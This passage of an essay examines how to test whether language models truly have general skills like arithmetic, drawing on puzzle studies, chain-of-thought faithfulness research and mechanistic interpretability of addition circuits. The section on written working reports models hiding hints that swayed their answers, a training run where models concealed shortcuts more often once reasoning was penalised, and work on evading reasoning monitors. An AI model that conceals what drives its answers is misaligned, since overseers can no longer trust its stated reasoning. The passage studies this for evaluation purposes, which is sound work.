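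Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) took an approach that says more about individual models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it needs, and had a language model rate questions from 63 tasks. They then examined how often each of 15 models succeeded as the demands increased. A common way to describe this relation is the curve

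$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

where $d$ is the level of demand, $\theta$ is the model's ability on that scale and $a$ is how steeply success falls as demand rises. A model with an ability of 3 has an even chance on questions with a demand of 3, if nothing else about them is difficult.

Zhou and colleagues used these ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, including questions from tasks and benchmarks that the predicting program had not been trained on. Their predictions were better than those of programs that used the question's text directly, especially on new benchmarks. This is evidence that a model's success follows demands that many tasks share, which the correlations alone could not establish. The ratings also give testers a principled way to choose varied problems, by covering every level of each relevant demand.

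However, the predictions can only be as good as the scales, and a rating of how much reasoning a question needs may not capture what makes it hard for a particular network. Some networks could find the last digits of a product but not the middle ones, and could do short sums but not long ones, even though the middle digits need no more knowledge and the long sums no more insight.

A more direct test of generality would be to change one skill in a model and see what happens to the others. If two tasks depend on a shared method, training that improves the method on one should usually help with the other. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training Phi-3.5 on 10,000 school problems with one extra condition and then testing it on problems made from different templates. It got slightly better at problems with one extra condition and worse at problems with two, so the training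 had not strengthened a method that the two kinds of problem shared.

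## What the working and the internal mechanism add

Ryle thought that a teacher who watches a boy at work, or hears him justify his steps, can reach a verdict sooner than one who sees only the answers. A tester of language models has two substitutes for watching. Most models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers who have a model's parameters can record and alter its internal activity while it calculates. The boy's working is good evidence because he gets the answer by doing it, so a model's written working is equally good evidence only if the model gets its answer by doing that working.

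### Stated rules and intended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to solve puzzles and state the rule behind each answer. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-1 but simpler. Each is built around one concept, such as "above and below". The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fits the examples but misses the concept, or wrong.

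In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 stated that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number (an arbitrary label that lets a model read the grid as text), and removing the first two. Gemini's rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude proposed finding the rarest numbers and taking the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

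| Model | Right answers, grids given as numbers | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Right answers, grids given as images | Intended rule stated, grids given as images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw images, got 73 percent of the puzzles right, and only about 7 percent of their right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. When the models were given the puzzles as numbers, their scores overstated how often they had found the intended concept. Their scores understated it when they were given images, partly because they often misjudged the size of the grid.

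A stated rule is useful because it picks out one of the many rules that fit any set of examples. A tester who reads Gemini's rule knows to renumber the colours next and see whether the answer changes.

There are several reasons for caution. People might also have used the numbers if they had seen them, and the researchers could not classify about 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct answers. When each model tried 48 of the puzzles three times, its three rules fell into the same category for only a little over half of the puzzles, so a single stated rule is weak evidence that the model has a consistent method. The answer followed from the stated rule in more than 90 percent of the cases the researchers examined, but we would expect this whether the model used the rule to produce the answer or found the answer first and then described a rule to fit it.

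### Working that leaves out what produced the answer

Researchers can test the second possibility by adding something to the prompt that could change the model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, the reasoning usually read like an ordinary argument for the answer.

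Training can make such omissions more common. Google's "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely", published on October 13, 2026, describes a training run in which the developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved.

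Despite these results, written working can be informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model can use a professor's hint without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in the text. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When they made the hidden influence complicated enough that the model had to work through it in writing, the influence was visible in the working.

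A tester can find out whether a model depends on its working by changing a step and letting the model continue. In 7,368 ÷ 24, for example, 24 goes into 73 three times with 1 left over. If the tester changes the 1 to a 2, a model that uses its working should then divide 26 and then 28, and answer 311 with 4 left over. If the model still answers 307, it either got the answer some other way or noticed the error and corrected it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried changes like this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and found that dependence on the working varied greatly between tasks, and that larger models often depended on it less. This fits Barman and colleagues' finding that a model's correct sums seldom matched its own recorded steps.

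Written working is strongest as evidence when a problem is too long for the model to solve without it. On short problems, it is more like an explanation given afterwards, and Ryle recognised that many boys who can divide explain it poorly.

### Explaining a procedure and carrying it out

A model can also describe a method correctly but give the wrong answer. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both said 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Yet both could correctly describe how to compare decimals, and Claude compared the same two numbers correctly when it used them as a worked example.

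Zhang attributes this to the design of language models, arguing that learning to predict the next token does not connect the description of a procedure with its execution, and that the network can only approximate exact operations on symbols. Zhang therefore expects the problem to persist in larger models. The examples are real, but the claim of impossibility is too strong. The networks that Bai and colleagues repaired have the same basic design, and one of them got every four-digit multiplication in the test right.

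In a more controlled comparison, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five strong models on 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each puzzle, the model had to write a program that carried out the rule, judge whether five new examples obeyed it, make up an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The three best models solved 84 to 89 percent of the puzzles in the usual way. Across all five models, the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five extra tasks ranged from 21 to 58 percent. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 90 percent chance of passing each of five independent tasks would pass all five only 59 percent of the time.

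In a follow-up, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every task and set ten new versions of the tasks for each. When they ran the model's original programs on up to 10,000 new grids, every program was still judged correct. But the model itself failed at least one new version on 15 of the 20 puzzles. It passed 70 percent of the new versions on average, which would correspond to about 91 percent on each of the other four tasks if its mistakes were independent. The model had therefore stated the rules correctly, in a form a computer could follow without error, but still made mistakes when it applied them itself.

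The researchers used low settings for reasoning effort and did not formally compare the results with those of people, who also make mistakes when they apply rules they know. A correct explanation is good evidence that a model has identified the rule, but the tester still has to count mistakes to learn how reliably the model follows it. Those mistakes may not matter if the model is allowed to write and run a program.

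### Finding information inside a network and showing that it is used

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal activity to work out what computation produces its answers. Their simplest technique is the probe, a small program trained to read some fact, such as the digit about to be carried, from that activity. Millière and Buckner warn that a successful probe does not show that the network uses the fact. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not use it.

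In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found that internal activity can reflect the operation a puzzle requires, even in a model that does not solve such puzzles reliably. They generated 1,600 new grid puzzles and examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B while it read the examples. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar activity. The activity for one puzzle was closer to that for a puzzle with the same operation than to that for a puzzle with a different one 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity reduced this only to 72 percent. The model solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent. Mondorf and colleagues did not alter the activity to see whether the answers changed, so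 they cannot say whether the model relies on these groupings.

Researchers can test this by intervening on the network. In *activation patching*, they run the network on one problem, replace one part's activity with its activity on another problem, and check whether the answer changes. They can also switch a part off. If the network can then no longer add but keeps its other abilities, it was using that part to add.

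### A small network that adds by rotation

The best-understood case is a small network that learned clock arithmetic. Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). According to the summary of their finding in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023), the network turns addition into rotation about a circle.

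On an ordinary clock face, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, one full turn and 60 degrees more, which points to 2. Nanda's network worked on a clock with 113 positions. It represented each number by the sines and cosines of several such angles and used the standard formulas for adding angles to combine them. For the sum of $a$ and $b$, its score for each possible answer $c$ was roughly

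$$\sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a + b - c)\right)$$

where the values of $k$ are rotation speeds. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. At a single speed, the neighbouring answers can score almost as well, but they do not score well at all the speeds at once. The network used five speeds, and it failed when the researchers removed them from its activity.

This clock has 12,769 possible problems, and the network was trained on about 30 percent of them. The formula treats every pair of numbers in the same way, which explains why the network gets the others right. But this network can't represent the number 113, so its method is general only within a fixed range.

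In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that other networks trained on the same task can use a different method. A tester who wants to know whether a network has the capacity doesn't need to care which of the two it uses, just as a teacher doesn't need to care which correct method of division a student has learned.

### How language models add short numbers

The internal workings of language models are harder to analyse, and researchers disagree about what they have found. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, including Llama3-8B, on arithmetic problems with numbers up to about 1,000. They found that about 200 neurons (small computing units) in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent of the layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of the models' arithmetic. Most of these neurons responded to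 a simple pattern. In the problem 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron became active because the answer lay between 150 and 180, and raised the score of every number in that range.

Such neurons can produce the right answer only in combination. Suppose that one makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers from 140 to 165, and a third for answers that end in 8. The right answer, 158, is the only number that all three make more likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memory.

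To check this, they switched off all the neurons of one type. On problems that fitted the pattern, accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points, a larger drop than on other problems. On problems that the model got wrong, the relevant neurons tended to give the right answer less total support, though there was no shortage of them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they traced how it adds 36 and 59. One route estimated the answer at about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together the two routes gave 95. The part that handled a 6 and a 9 also became active in text with no sum in it, such as a journal citation where the model had to work out the year from the volume number.

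When someone asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and you carry the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from many texts. People give mistaken explanations too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and none of them mentioned position. The model's false account is therefore no evidence that it cannot add, though it is a reason for testers not to rely on such accounts to learn how it adds.

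The two-route method gives the correct sum whenever its estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum and its last digit is right, because only one number fits both. If the true sum is 95, an estimate of 92 gives the right answer, since 95 is the nearest number ending in 5. An estimate of 89 would wrongly give 85. Where the estimates are always close enough, the method is as reliable as carrying. It cannot be extended to twenty-digit numbers, though, because the estimate would need to be correct to about nineteen digits. For long numbers, the model has to work through the digits in smaller groups and get the carries right.

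### Carrying in longer sums

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, a small model that reads numbers one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so at each digit it has to work out what will be carried from columns it has not yet written. Wen and colleagues define the *carry potential* at a position as

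$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the total in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is the whole-number part of $\Phi$. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

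The model's internal activity varied smoothly with the carry potential, as if the model estimated this quantity and then rounded it down. Its mistakes were mostly off by one and concentrated where the potential was close to a whole number. This is roughly the pattern expected if the estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The chance of a wrong carry would then be practically zero at a potential of 0.5, about 2 percent at 0.9 and 42 percent at 0.99. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards a larger or smaller carry, the digit changed accordingly, and a smaller push was enough when the potential was close to a whole number.

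A tester can use this to choose which sums to set. In 214 + 352 + 433, every column adds up to 9, so the potential for the hundreds is 0.99 and a small error produces a false carry. A sum with longer numbers and the same property would be a severe test of this model. A teacher would have little reason to give it to a child, who starts from the right and finds it easy because nothing is carried.

The internal mechanism also helps to explain what kind of failure this is. The model seems to have part of the method, in that it adds each column well but estimates the carry imprecisely. When Wen and colleagues read the column totals from the model's internal activity and supplied the correct carries, they raised the share of correct digits from about 86 to 96 percent.

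Smaller networks can learn to carry properly. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes small networks, trained only on arithmetic, that come to use some of their parts for addition in subtraction too. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small network trained to multiply represents the carry explicitly when each digit of the answer has a space before it, and uses that space to hold the carry for the digit that follows. The paper suggests that large models lack such a mechanism because nothing in their training data forced them to carry systematically. If so, a bag of heuristics results from how a model was trained and how its numbers were written, and another model may do better.

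### The same sum in different forms

Inspection may also show whether a model that can do a calculation in one form but not in another lacks a method or only fails to use it. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama-3-8B the same calculations as plain arithmetic, word problems and computer code. The model got 97 percent of multiplications right in code, 75 percent in plain arithmetic and 65 percent in word problems. Yet many of the same neurons contributed to the answers in all three forms, and switching them off made performance worse in all three.

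For cases where the model had succeeded in one form and failed in another, the researchers then copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared mechanism, not from separate mechanisms for each form.

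The shared neurons are good evidence that the model does not learn arithmetic separately for each form. The repairs are weaker evidence than they appear from the figures. The copied activity comes from the second half of the network, just before the model answers, and by then it may already contain the answer to that sum. Copying it could therefore supply the answer even if the failed run was not close to finding it.

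### Proofs from a network's parameters

All these studies test networks on samples of problems. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used their understanding of a network's mechanism to prove how accurate the network is across all possible inputs.

They trained 151 very small networks to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. They examined the parameters and found that the network gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies the number that gets the most.

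The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof uses the network's weighted averaging of the numbers it attends to, so it only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on every such input that can be made from four given numbers, it must also be right on those four numbers. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume that the approximation errors do as much harm as possible.

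| What the proof relies on | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| How the network's parts combine | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Also how attention finds the largest number | 70.2% | About 2 million |
| The same, but ignoring which parts barely vary | 34.9% | About 2 million |

The figures are averages over the 151 networks. The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. The proofs in the last two rows use the same amount of computation, but the one that uses more knowledge of the mechanism guarantees twice the accuracy. A vague or mistaken explanation leads to a weak guarantee, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to judge explanations of networks.

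A tester could run one of these networks on 299 random inputs. It would probably make no mistakes, and the tester could then be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is at most 1 percent. That is tighter than the proof's bound of 95.3 percent accuracy and takes very little work. But the proof removes the small chance that the sample misled the tester, and it does not depend on drawing the inputs fairly.

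Such proofs quickly become harder as the network grows. These networks have a single layer and lack some of the parts that language models have. Even so, assuming the worst about each small unexplained part produced a total error far larger than the real one, and some of the proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues see this build-up of error as the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. The guarantee also covers only inputs of four numbers below 64. To prove an open-ended capacity, researchers would need both a system that can take inputs of any length and a proof that covers all of them.

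### Does inspection escape the limits of testing?

Unless researchers have a proof, their account of a mechanism also rests on a finite set of experiments. Nikankin and colleagues used only problems the model had answered correctly, with 100 for each operation to find the relevant parts and another 100 to check them. The parts they found accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance by their measure. The remaining 4 percent may be unimportant, or it may include something that matters only on problems they did not try.

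Different researchers have also described the same models in different ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models represent numbers on a helix, a kind of spiral, and add by rotating it, much as Nanda's network does. Nikankin and colleagues describe two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as using a bag of heuristics. The two accounts may be compatible, since a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 8 could get its signal from a rotation. Nikankin's group regards such rotations as one part of a larger mechanism. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic.

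Inspecting the internal mechanism nevertheless provides evidence that more answers cannot. A hundred right answers show only that the system was right a hundred times. If the same few parts produced all hundred, and altering those parts changes the answers as the researchers predicted, there is reason to expect the same process to produce the next answer. A rival rule such as quivision would require a further mechanism to recognise the problems the system has already done, and researchers can look for one. They can search almost all of a small network, but in a large one they cannot yet rule out an exception in the unexplained part.

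### Whether heuristics can amount to a capacity

A language model that adds by using a "bag of heuristics" may still have the ability to add. Harding and Sharadin's view of Kevin suggests this, since they hold that rules of thumb which always give the right verdict can amount to an ability. Pupils also rely on memory when they do long division, because they have learnt their multiplication tables by heart, and we still say that they can divide.

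But the boy can multiply numbers of any length using the hundred one-digit products he has memorised, because he combines them with a procedure he can repeat for as long as there are digits left. For a language model, the important question is therefore how it joins one group of digits to the next. A model that added numbers below 1,000 with a bag of heuristics could still have an open-ended capacity if it carried correctly between groups. The study of heuristics doesn't show whether it does, because all the numbers in it were short enough for the model to read as single units. The study of ten-digit sums examined the joins between groups and found them imprecise in at least one small model.

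The range of inputs a mechanism must handle also depends on the claim. A mechanism that works on every number below 1,000 supports the claim that a model can check a shopping bill, but not the claim that it can add in general.

### Why people do not have to pass this inspection

Chen and colleagues' argument implies that it may be unfair to demand a diagram of a machine's circuits if we credit a boy with long division after twenty answers. Block argues that intelligence depends on internal processing, but this alone does not answer the objection, since nobody inspects the boy's processing either.

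The better answer is that the teacher already knows enough about children to need much less inspection. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argues that the inference from behaviour would be more plausible for a silicon-based alien than for a present-day computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. That may overstate the case for the alien, since we would know nothing about its mistakes. Still, inspection makes up for missing background knowledge, and a tester with decades of records about one stable kind of model would need less inspection.

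### What would settle the matter

An account of a mechanism would justify confidence in untested cases if it passed tests of its own. Researchers who claim to know how a model divides should be able to predict which problems it will get wrong, how often, and what wrong answers it will give, including on numbers much longer than those they studied. They should also be able to predict what happens when they damage one step. For example, if they disabled the part that writes zeros, the model should answer 37 to 7,368 ÷ 24, like the pupil who never learned that step. The equivalent test for written working is to change a line and check whether the model gives the answer that the changed line implies.

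These predictions could make a general capacity very probable. To make it certain, researchers would have to prove from the parameters that the steps are right for inputs of every length and that the rest of the network never interferes. Nobody is close to doing this for a large language model. It may be easier to let the model write a division program and prove that the program is correct, since a division program is short and such proofs are routine. Testers would then only have to measure how reliably the model writes the program, runs it and copies the result.
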